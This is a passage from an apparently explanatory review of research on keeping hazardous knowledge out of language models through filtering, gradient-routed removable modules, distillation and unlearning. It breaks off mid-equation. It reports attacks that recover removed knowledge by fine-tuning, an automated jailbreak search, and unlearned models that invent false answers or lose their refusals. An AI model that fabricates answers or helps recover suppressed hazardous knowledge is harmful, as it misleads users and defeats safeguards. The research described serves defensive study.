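Deleting every document that states a fact may still leave enough hints for a model to infer it. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about the distances and directions between these cities and others. For example, one statement gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km.

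No single statement identifies Paris. The distance from Sydney narrows the possibilities to a circle on the globe, the distance from a second city usually leaves two points, and a third distance determines which one is right. All the reference cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a nearby city. After training, it could often identify City 50337's country and what people ate there without writing out any reasoning. Across ten training runs, it did so consistently more often than a baseline that used the wrong city names.

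The model seems to have made the inference during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements into its prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

So leaving a fact out of the training text does not guarantee that the model won't learn it. It is much less clear how far this applies to hazardous knowledge. The models had already learned about Paris, including its cuisine and position, and only had to attach a new name to it. They had about 5,000 consistent statements per city, in a training run that contained nothing else. Even then the ability was unreliable, and on a similar task the models failed to learn some simple mathematical functions. By contrast, a method for making a pathogen more dangerous has many details, and any hints that survive a filter are scattered among hundreds of millions of unrelated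 documents.

Later work has examined more kinds of such inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies whether models use facts from earlier training documents to explain examples they are given later. It also reviews evidence that models can describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it, and that they absorb claims from reliable sources more readily than from unreliable ones. None of these experiments tests whether a model can reconstruct dangerous knowledge from text that passed a filter. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed that as an open question.

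The filtering experiments give partial evidence on whether models can infer the removed knowledge from what remains. EleutherAI's filtered models kept nearly all of their general knowledge, which they could have used to infer the WMDP answers, but they did little or no better than guessing on the cloze test. If larger models inferred missing knowledge more easily, filtering should work less well as models grow. In the token-level study it worked better, although the largest model was small by current standards.

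These tests asked for immediate answers, and EleutherAI skipped the fine-tuning that turns a model into a fluent chatbot or agent. A model that can reason for thousands of tokens might derive things that a quick answer misses, depending on the kind of knowledge. Reasoning can't recover the year an organisation was founded, and people usually learn by experiment which mutation makes a virus resistant to a drug. The steps of a laboratory procedure are easier to derive because many follow from general training in the field. Filtering is therefore likely to work better for isolated findings than for skills. EleutherAI similarly distinguishes precise knowledge from tendencies such as toxicity, where filtering sometimes makes models easier to manipulate.

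### One filter, one model

Filtering also withholds knowledge from people who need it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it a "blunt instrument", because each filtered training run produces one model with fixed abilities. A company that wants one version for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest ones.

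*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests an approach that uses fewer resources. A developer could continue training a copy of the filtered model on the text that was removed. This should be reasonably efficient for the developer, who already has the text and the computing power, while still requiring considerable resources from an attacker. The approach works only if the filter can separate the restricted subject from related subjects. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

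## Removable modules and distillation: separating knowledge during training

If restricted knowledge were confined to a known part of the weights, a developer could give a vetted laboratory the full model and everyone else the same model without that part, with no need to train each version separately. Ordinary training doesn't isolate knowledge this way, because each document can change every weight. Gradient routing does so by controlling which weights each text can update. Distillation starts later, with a model that has already learned the restricted material. The developer suppresses that knowledge, then trains a new model on the suppressed model's outputs.

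### Which weights learn from which text

After each prediction in training, a calculation called backpropagation works back from the last layer to the first to find how each weight should change to make the right token more likely. The results are the gradients. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of them depending on the text. At selected layers, they replace the output $a$ with

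$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

Here $m$ is a list of zeros and ones chosen for the text, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. Since $a'$ always equals $a$, the prediction stays the same, but no gradient passes back through the entries where $m$ is zero.

In the first test, whenever the next token was "California", a 303-million-parameter model could learn only through one entry in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely tied to "California", but it was also tied to "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", even though learning for those words had not been restricted.

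Once routing has trained one part of the model to do something useful, the model also relies on that part to predict related text, which leaves less error for other weights to correct by learning the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. No filter catches every hazardous document, and the whole model learns from those it misses. With routing, absorption should confine most of what the model learns from unlabeled hazardous documents to the part that the developer will delete.

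One method of removing knowledge adds extra neurons to a model before training, routes the restricted text to them and deletes them afterwards. In a test on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When some of these stories were unlabelled, deleting the neurons removed more of the knowledge than filtering the training data did, even after fine-tuning on 64 stories from the forget set. When all of them were labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the effect grew as more text was routed.

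The removal was less clean in a test on a 700-million-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 on biology papers from WMDP's forget set. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and retrained it briefly on two of the papers. After this, the removal was selective but modest, with the loss 0.182 above its original level on the papers and 0.032 above it on web text. The model therefore assigned about 17% less probability to a typical correct token in the papers than it originally did, and 3% less on the web.

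*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* adds that the designated part must be large enough to hold the dangerous knowledge, or the model will store some of it elsewhere.

### Masking the weights directly

The 2024 method also lets some restricted knowledge into the shared weights. A mask on a neuron's activation $a$ protects the weights that feed into the neuron, but the gradient for its output vector $w$ doesn't pass through the mask, so $w$ still learns from the restricted text. The mask also blocks the gradient that would have passed through the neuron to earlier layers, which distorts what those layers learn.

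Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fix both problems with a method they call Selective Gradient Masking. They compute every gradient as usual and, just before the update, set those of the shared weights to zero. What happens depends on the label:

| Text | What makes the prediction | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | The whole model | Only the removable part |
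| Labelled as general | The shared part alone | Only the shared part |
| No label | The whole model | The whole model |

The general text trains the shared part to manage without the removable one, so that deletion does less damage.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label and could therefore teach the whole model. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

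$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Leakage for a filter is 1 by definition, because the model learns fully from every token the filter misses. With routing, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, missing labels would weaken routing less in larger models, but the models tested are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

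A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model, with biology as the restricted subject. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared the result with a narrow filter, which dropped biology articles, and a broad one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also learned everything else more slowly, which was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation.

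They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the narrow filter, and 350 after both the broad filter and masking. The figure for masking slightly overstates its resistance to relearning, because the masked model was also a little worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak, narrowly filtered model, the two relearned biology at about the same rate. All these models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

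### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They work mostly at AE Studio, a software company, and collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. The layer's usual MLP, which they call the core, is always on, and the modules add to its output:

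$$h_{\mathrm{out}} = E_{\mathrm{core}}(h_{\mathrm{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\mathrm{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. In their 800-million-parameter model, the core has 6,400 neurons per layer and each module has 640. Some other modular designs train a router to pick a module for each token. GRAM has no router, because the label on the training text decides which modules are on. Training then works as follows:

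1. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, with the other modules off. The virology module always learns from the result. The core and the rest of the shared weights learn from only some of the batches, 30% or 50% in the main experiments, and stay frozen for the others.
2. On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns. For 20% or 50% of these batches, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.
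3. When the model is in use, the developer sets $m_i$ to 0 for every subject that a user should not have, or deletes those neurons altogether.

The second step uses a random module because a module that was never trained on general text makes the model worse at it. In a test on children's stories, a model trained without this step did clearly worse on general text with a module on than with all of them off. But when a module was on for every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

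Freezing the core on all virology text would isolate the subject best. It would also prevent the core from learning things in virology papers that are useful elsewhere, and the virology module would have a weaker core to build on. The size of this loss is easiest to see with the measure Roland and colleagues use for all their results.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues start from a model's loss on text about a subject. Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, so they convert each one into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the text, restricted subjects included, and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss on the subject after $s$ steps. A model with loss $\ell$ then has the compute ratio

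$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\mathrm{ordinary}})}$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary model's final loss. The ratio is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to get as good as the model in question.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology follows $L(s) = 5s^{-0.1}$, ending at 1.991. A GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 2.133. The ordinary model reached that loss at step $(5/2.133)^{10}$, or about 5,000, so the compute ratio is 0.5. This does not mean that half of the facts are gone, and the loss is only 7% higher. General text teaches any model a fair amount about viruses, so the useful comparison is with the ratio of a filtered model, not with zero.

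On the children's stories, always freezing the core on restricted text gave a compute ratio of 0.90 for general text, 0.88 for restricted topics with their module on and 0.69 for the same topics with it off. Never freezing it raised these to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Cleaner removal therefore lowers quality somewhat on both general text and restricted topics with the module on.

### Children's stories and dual-use papers

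The first of GRAM's three main experiments used two million short stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics had their own modules. With all four modules deleted, the compute ratios were 0.61 for stories about deadlines, 0.69 for aliens, 0.90 for bygone eras and 0.85 for cultural traditions. Roland and colleagues also trained a model from scratch without any stories on these four topics, and its ratios were 0.64, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.84, in the same order.

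In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model had him meet a small alien with big, round eyes when the alien module was on, and find tiny silver robots working in the fields when it was off. The story written with the module off still made sense and had no apparent refusal or gap.

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code, with about 40 million tokens each. Besides filtering, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with two other methods:

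- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a trained model and learns small matrices to add to its weights. Here the developer trains a model on filtered text and then makes a separate adapter for each restricted subject.
- MaxEnt is an unlearning method. It takes a model that has learned everything and trains it to give every possible next token the same probability on restricted text, while it keeps predicting other text as before.

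The compute ratios in the table are averages over five versions of the model, one with no restricted subjects and four with one restricted subject each. For the last column, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
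| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering, then LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the MaxEnt models and an ordinary model, but only about a tenth of the gap for filtering and LoRA (last column). MaxEnt looked like the most thorough method before fine-tuning, but it had only suppressed the knowledge, and a small amount of text brought most of it back.

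For GRAM, fine-tuning closed about a fifth of the gap, so deleting a module seems to leave slightly more knowledge behind than filtering does. This is plausible because the core had learned from half of the restricted batches. The attack was also small compared with EleutherAI's, which fine-tuned filtered models on 305 million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge from any of these models, even the filtered ones.

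GRAM did better than filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to transfer, because a GRAM model learns from all four subjects and a filtered model learns from at most one. But GRAM's training also sampled the restricted text at three or four times its share of the data, so the comparison isn't quite even.

The most important advantage of GRAM and LoRA over filtering is that each used the computation of one training run, while filtering needed five runs to produce the five versions. GRAM's modules also combine better than LoRA's adapters. With all four modules on, a combination that never occurred in training, GRAM's virology score was 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the virology module alone. The four modules therefore give 16 usable versions of one model. LoRA's virology score fell from 0.95 with the virology adapter alone to 0.78 with all four adapters on, and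 its performance on general text also got worse.

### Missing labels and larger models

All of these results are for data in which every document has the right label. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after removing half of the labels. A filter has to treat unlabelled text as general, so half of the restricted text stays in the training data. GRAM runs unlabelled text through all its modules and trains the whole model on it. The removed subjects had a compute ratio of 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under both filtering and LoRA, which is consistent with the modules absorbing much of the unlabelled text.

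Roland and colleagues reported a narrower gap after fine-tuning, with 0.76 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Real filters also miss much less than half of their target. In EleutherAI's tests, the list of technical terms missed about 2% of hazardous web documents. The missing labels here were random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that describe a hazardous method in everyday words. If none of the labelled text resembles those documents, the module may not absorb them.

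The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute ratio for the removed subjects fell from 0.70 to 0.42 with GRAM and from 0.67 to 0.42 with filtering. Fine-tuning restored the removed knowledge completely in the smallest models, raising the ratio to 1.09 with GRAM and 1.05 with filtering, but hardly at all in the largest, where the ratio rose to 0.45 with both methods.

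Part of that second trend comes from the design. The attacker always had half a million tokens per subject, which is about a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject but only 0.2% of the largest model's. An attacker targeting a larger model could use more data. Roland and colleagues could also do only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

The falling ratios are also easy to misread because each one compares a model with an ordinary model of the same size, and ordinary models improve quickly as they grow. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The absolute level is what matters for misuse, and these experiments can't rule out that a very large model without its virology module would be better at virology than a small model trained on the subject.

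The experiments measured loss and did not test whether the models could use their knowledge to perform tasks. Loss usually tracks performance on real tasks, but a model's average loss could rise only slightly even though it no longer knows a critical step in a dangerous procedure, or rise a lot even though it still knows that step. Roland and colleagues also did not train their models further to make them chatbots, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it isn't sure it ever will.

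### Two models with the same outputs

Routing requires the developer to decide before training what it might later want to remove. Distillation can come afterwards. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. At each token, the student learns to reduce

$$D = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. This is zero only if they agree on every token. Developers already use distillation to make small, cheap models from large ones.

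Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used distillation to test whether perfect outputs would amount to removal. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an untaught model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the untaught model's predictions on both languages until $D$ was close to zero. The bilingual model now behaved almost exactly like one that had never seen Korean, so few unlearning methods could do better if judged by outputs.

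When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned the language much faster than the untaught one learned it. They had also trained a student with random starting weights to copy the same predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the untaught model. They got the same pattern when the restricted skill was multiplication and division and the permitted one was addition and subtraction.

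Both students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, and differed only in their starting weights, so the faster one must have kept something useful from its earlier training on Korean. This is the clearest evidence that testing a model's outputs can't show that knowledge was removed, even when those outputs match an untaught model's on the restricted text.

### Suppress first, then distil

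Lee and colleagues replaced the teacher that had never been taught the restricted skill with a suppressed model, because a developer who already had an untaught model would not need to unlearn anything. They suppressed the new teacher using gradient ascent with a retain term, MaxEnt or RMU, then trained a student from random weights only on the teacher's predictions. In every case the student relearned the restricted skill more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

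The hidden knowledge doesn't pass to the student because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. By the same reasoning, distillation should remove only knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher solved only 62% of the permitted problems and still got 6.8% of the restricted ones right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. RMU's student was also less robust than MaxEnt's. A teacher that still reveals restricted facts when asked directly, as several unlearned models did on TOFU, would presumably pass them to its student.

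The suppression step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining text, because the rest of the text used for distillation can stay unlabelled. That is a large saving over filtering, which has to judge every document. But training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, on top of what the teacher cost. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a student that starts as a damaged copy of the teacher, a method they call UNDO:

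$$\theta_{\mathrm{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those at the start of training. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.05 and a random draw of 0.03 give 0.020 + 0.0018, or about 0.022. Most of the damage thus comes from shrinking the weights, and the noise adds little. Distillation then repairs the student until it performs nearly as well as the teacher on permitted text.

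More damage made it harder for the students to relearn the removed knowledge, but repairing them took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% of the computation. Two methods designed to resist relearning, SAM and RepNoise, lost much of their effect after 500 steps of fine-tuning.

These results come from small models and subjects that are unusually easy to separate. Korean shares little vocabulary with English, and it made up half of the training text. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO again slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training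 data. A company with the full data and more computing power might do better, but nobody has shown this yet.

One member of the team has since become more pessimistic about unlearning as a whole. They argue that because skills share weights, the effort needed to remove one permanently should grow with how much of that shared structure has to change, and that a method that is both easy and robust may not exist. On this view, heavy damage to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for robust removal, so developers still have to run relearning tests. The more hopeful practical advice is that companies already planning to distil a model could suppress dangerous knowledge first, at little extra cost.

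### Knowledge that does not separate cleanly

GRAM's 800-million-parameter experiment separated its four subjects very unevenly. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues measured compute ratios of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The general text contained no Lisp, and training on other programming languages evidently helps little with it. But a model can learn most of what it needs to predict cybersecurity papers from ordinary writing about computers. The LoRA model, whose base was trained on none of the restricted text, had almost the same ratios (0.10, 0.60 and 0.72), so the unevenness comes from the subjects, not from GRAM.

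Whether removing the last quarter of a model's cybersecurity knowledge makes it safer depends on what that quarter contains. Roland and colleagues looked at three sample sentences and found that deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialised terms, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence about nuclear physics. That is encouraging if the danger lies in specialist knowledge, but deleting the cybersecurity module won't stop a capable model that can work out an attack from a general understanding of networks and operating systems.

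Cloud and colleagues saw this problem as a reason to prefer routing. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a filter may either leave enough for a model to work out the rest or delete so much that the model is useless to biologists. Routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities. Cloud and colleagues claim only that this might improve the trade-off, not that it would eliminate it.

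The evidence that separating knowledge during training works better than filtering is mixed. Selective Gradient Masking got a better trade-off than filtering when trained on Wikipedia, where many articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology. With complete labels, GRAM only matched filtering. GRAM's clearest benefit is for people who need the restricted subject, who can get it back without a second training run. A medical student using the public version would lose about as much as with a filtered model.

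A GRAM model without its virology module could still learn virology from a prompt, as a filtered model could. In the discussion under Roland and colleagues' summary, one reply to this objection was that an attacker might have to supply millions of tokens, which the developer of a closed model could notice.

Anthropic includes such methods in its public position on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that dozens of companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He also wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open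 or closed.

The statement mentions modular training in half a sentence, as one of the methods that "may be" promising for making open-weight models safer, and includes no commitment to use it. For an open release, a developer would delete the modules before publishing the weights. Users would then have a model very similar to one trained on filtered data, while the developer kept the full version for vetted customers.

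Amodei thinks testing before release should settle whether such measures work. The comparison with MaxEnt shows that those tests would need to include fine-tuning. Of the four methods, MaxEnt had the lowest average score on the removed subjects before fine-tuning, so a regulator who tested the models only as delivered would have ranked it safest, even though it was the easiest to undo.

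## What a model loses when it cannot represent harmful content

Filtering and removable modules can leave a model with little knowledge of a restricted subject. A common objection is that this makes the model less safe in another way, because a model has to represent harm to recognise and avoid it. Most of the evidence for this objection concerns toxic language, such as insults and threats, and applies less well to knowledge of subjects such as virology.

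### Filtering out toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two large text collections. They made some versions by removing every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a tool that rates how likely a text is to be toxic, and others by removing the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive language and tested how well it could identify new examples.

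The models trained on data most heavily filtered for toxicity generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. A model trained without the least toxic documents was the best at identifying it on every test set. The smaller amount of training text doesn't explain the difference, since a separate filter for badly written documents improved identification even though it removed more than half of the data.

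Web pages contained much of the toxic text in one pretraining collection. When Longpre and colleagues left out the collection's largest set of web pages, accuracy on four identification tests fell by 0.8 to 3.4 points. These losses were fairly small, but fine-tuning every model on the labelled examples did not make up for what the filtered models had missed in pretraining.

### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove

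Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model that represents toxicity more clearly is also easier to make polite. (They are a different group from the one behind WMDP.) Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has more concepts to represent than there are numbers in its hidden state, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. They measure the overlap for concept $i$ as

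$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. Suppose toxicity lies along (1, 0) and informal speech along (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 0.6, so moving a hidden state 5 units away from toxicity also moves it 3 units away from informal speech. The less two directions overlap, the less damage it does to remove one of them.

In a toy model whose residual stream held only four numbers, the directions representing rare patterns in the training data overlapped heavily with those representing other patterns. The overlap dropped sharply as the rare patterns became more common. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text will represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with those of harmless concepts.

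To test this on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. Posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of each version's training data. The amount of clean text was the same for every version.

They then trained a toxicity probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate than with none. More heads also had unusually accurate probes, which is more useful because a developer would edit those heads. Of the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic in the model trained on 4chan text and about six in the clean model, so the clean model also represented toxicity, but less distinctly.

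Next they tried to reduce the toxicity of the models' output. Their main method, steering, shifts the outputs of the 30 best heads away from toxicity while the model runs. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for prompts about demographic groups, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. A higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% 4chan text |
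|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it raised the loss by 0.03 in both models. It reduced toxicity by 5 points in the clean model and by 33 in the 4chan model. Strong steering is harder to judge because some of the fall in toxicity may simply reflect worse text. It lowered the probability of a typical correct token by about 46% in the 4chan model and 24% in the clean model. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model's advantage under weak steering was much smaller, with a toxicity score of 20.1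 compared with 24.8 for the clean model.

The benefit also depends on the treatment, and was substantial for preference training but tiny for ordinary fine-tuning. With steering, it peaked at around 10% 4chan text. Models trained on more than that were more toxic after steering, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues also tried an automated jailbreak search on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the search succeeded on 38.5% of them in the 4chan model and 46% in the clean model, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded on about 80% in both models.

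These experiments support a modest version of the objection. More exposure to toxic language during training made toxicity easier to suppress, at least in a small model trained briefly. But steering only suppresses the toxicity, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model without steering gets a model more toxic than the clean one.

### Why facts and dispositions may differ

EleutherAI had to explain why filtering worked so well for hazardous biology when it seemed to backfire for toxicity. In 2025 Maini and colleagues, in work separate from TOFU, also found that models trained on text filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to attack with prompts, even after safety training. When EleutherAI attacked those models, they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing a few bad examples could make them misbehave.

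EleutherAI proposes that knowledge and "propensities" have different sources. A protocol for working with a pathogen contains specific quantities, materials and steps that appear in only a small fraction of documents, and a model that has read none of those documents has no good way to guess them. Rudeness needs no special information. A model that knows ordinary words and what an insult is can write one, and a few examples in the prompt will show it the style. Complying with a harmful request takes even less, since the developer trains the model to follow instructions in other contexts.

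EleutherAI speculates that filtering out pathogen protocols removes information a model would need to cause harm, while filtering out toxic text leaves its ability to cause harm mostly intact and weakens its understanding of what to avoid. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of filter in otherwise identical models.

A model trained on filtered data can still get hazardous information from papers that a user pastes into the prompt, and it may not recognise the request as one it should decline.

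*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed medical text from training data token by token, reports that the filtered models generalised from refusal training better than an unfiltered model did. The researchers had expected that a model might need to know about medicine to refuse medical questions properly, and they call the result surprising.

One reason may be that a model can recognise a subject while knowing little about it. In one version of the researchers' method, medical words stay in the text as context, but the model never learns to predict them. The researchers point out that it could still form useful representations of those words. In the other version, a placeholder replaces each medical word. Even then, a model may be able to learn to decline questions full of unfamiliar terms.

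Unfamiliar vocabulary would be enough for a model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to tell acceptable requests from harmful ones within it. The restricted subject here was all of medicine. A model that has to help with vaccine design but decline to help make a virus more transmissible needs to understand the difference between them.

To shape a model's dispositions, adding training text may work better than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding artificial documents about AI that behaves well improved models' behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI. The paper suggests that filtering especially harmful examples can still be useful, combined with adding good examples and putting the bad ones in context.

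### Unlearned models that make things up

A model that has lost a subject should ideally tell the user so. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology material and found none that made models do this reliably. When they asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of the risk to patients' hearts, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, and one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. The invented description is more dangerous because a user might believe it, whereas the repeated tokens are obviously nonsense.

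Multiple-choice questions can make such models look more honest than they are. When the researchers added "I don't know" as option E, models unlearned with gradient ascent and its variants chose it often. But they chose E about as often when it contained an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California". The NPO model had learned to avoid the letters A to D. When the options were in random order, it chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

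Gu and colleagues also asked the questions in open-ended form and, if a model declined, asked again. The table gives the share of questions each model declined.

| Model | Declined once | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training on "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

With RMU alone, the model was no more likely to say it didn't know an answer than the original model, which could answer many of the questions correctly. Training it to say "I don't know" produced refusals, but the model dropped most of them when the user asked again.

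Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, replaces RMU's random vector with a refusal direction, much as Dang and colleagues had done. Gu and colleagues compute this direction from 20 prompts that the RMU model had declined. ReVa's model did better than the original on two tests of consistency with ordinary questions. When applied to BLUR, another method that disrupts hidden states, ReVa raised the share of questions declined both times to 63%.

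It is less clear that ReVa makes a model honest. Gu and colleagues criticise one method for teaching a model to say "I don't know" when it can still pick the right answers, which they call masked knowledge. But retraining on school mathematics showed that RMU also leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether their models could relearn it. A ReVa model that says it doesn't know may also have masked knowledge, only at a deeper level, so "I can't help with that" would be a more accurate reply.

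Removing a subject from a model's training data doesn't by itself make the model admit ignorance of it. After ordinary chat training, the token-filtered models still answered common medical questions, and their answers were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. A model can admit ignorance only if it can recognise that a question is about the removed subject.

### Unlearning that destroys refusal

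Developers often add knowledge and safety training in stages, and unlearning at the end can undo the safety training. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, Sweeney (2026) first taught small models 64 secret codes for invented projects and then trained them to refuse questions about those projects. The last step was to make them forget the codes.

Sweeney measured refusal by the margin $m$, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant reply, and compared three models:

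$$\text{closure} = \frac{m_{\mathrm{edited}} - m_{\mathrm{final}}}{m_{\mathrm{reference}} - m_{\mathrm{final}}}$$

Here "final" is the model before unlearning, and "reference" is a model that had the same safety training but never learned the codes. A closure of 1 means the edited model refuses as firmly as the reference, 0 means unlearning did not change its refusals, and a negative value means unlearning weakened them.

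Gradient ascent made the codes harder to extract, but its average closure in a model with 1.5 billion parameters was −43. If the final model's margin were 10 and the reference model's were 11, the edited model's margin would be 10 − 43 = −33. The margin would have gone from strongly favoring refusal to strongly favoring compliance. The exact size of the closure means little, because a small gap between the final and reference models inflates it. But closure was negative in every setting, including a single run with a 9-billion-parameter model, even though the training loss included a safety term.

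The likely mechanism is that safety training leaves the model near a low point of the safety loss $\mathcal{L}_S$. For a step of size $\alpha$ in direction $d$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_S \cdot d + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

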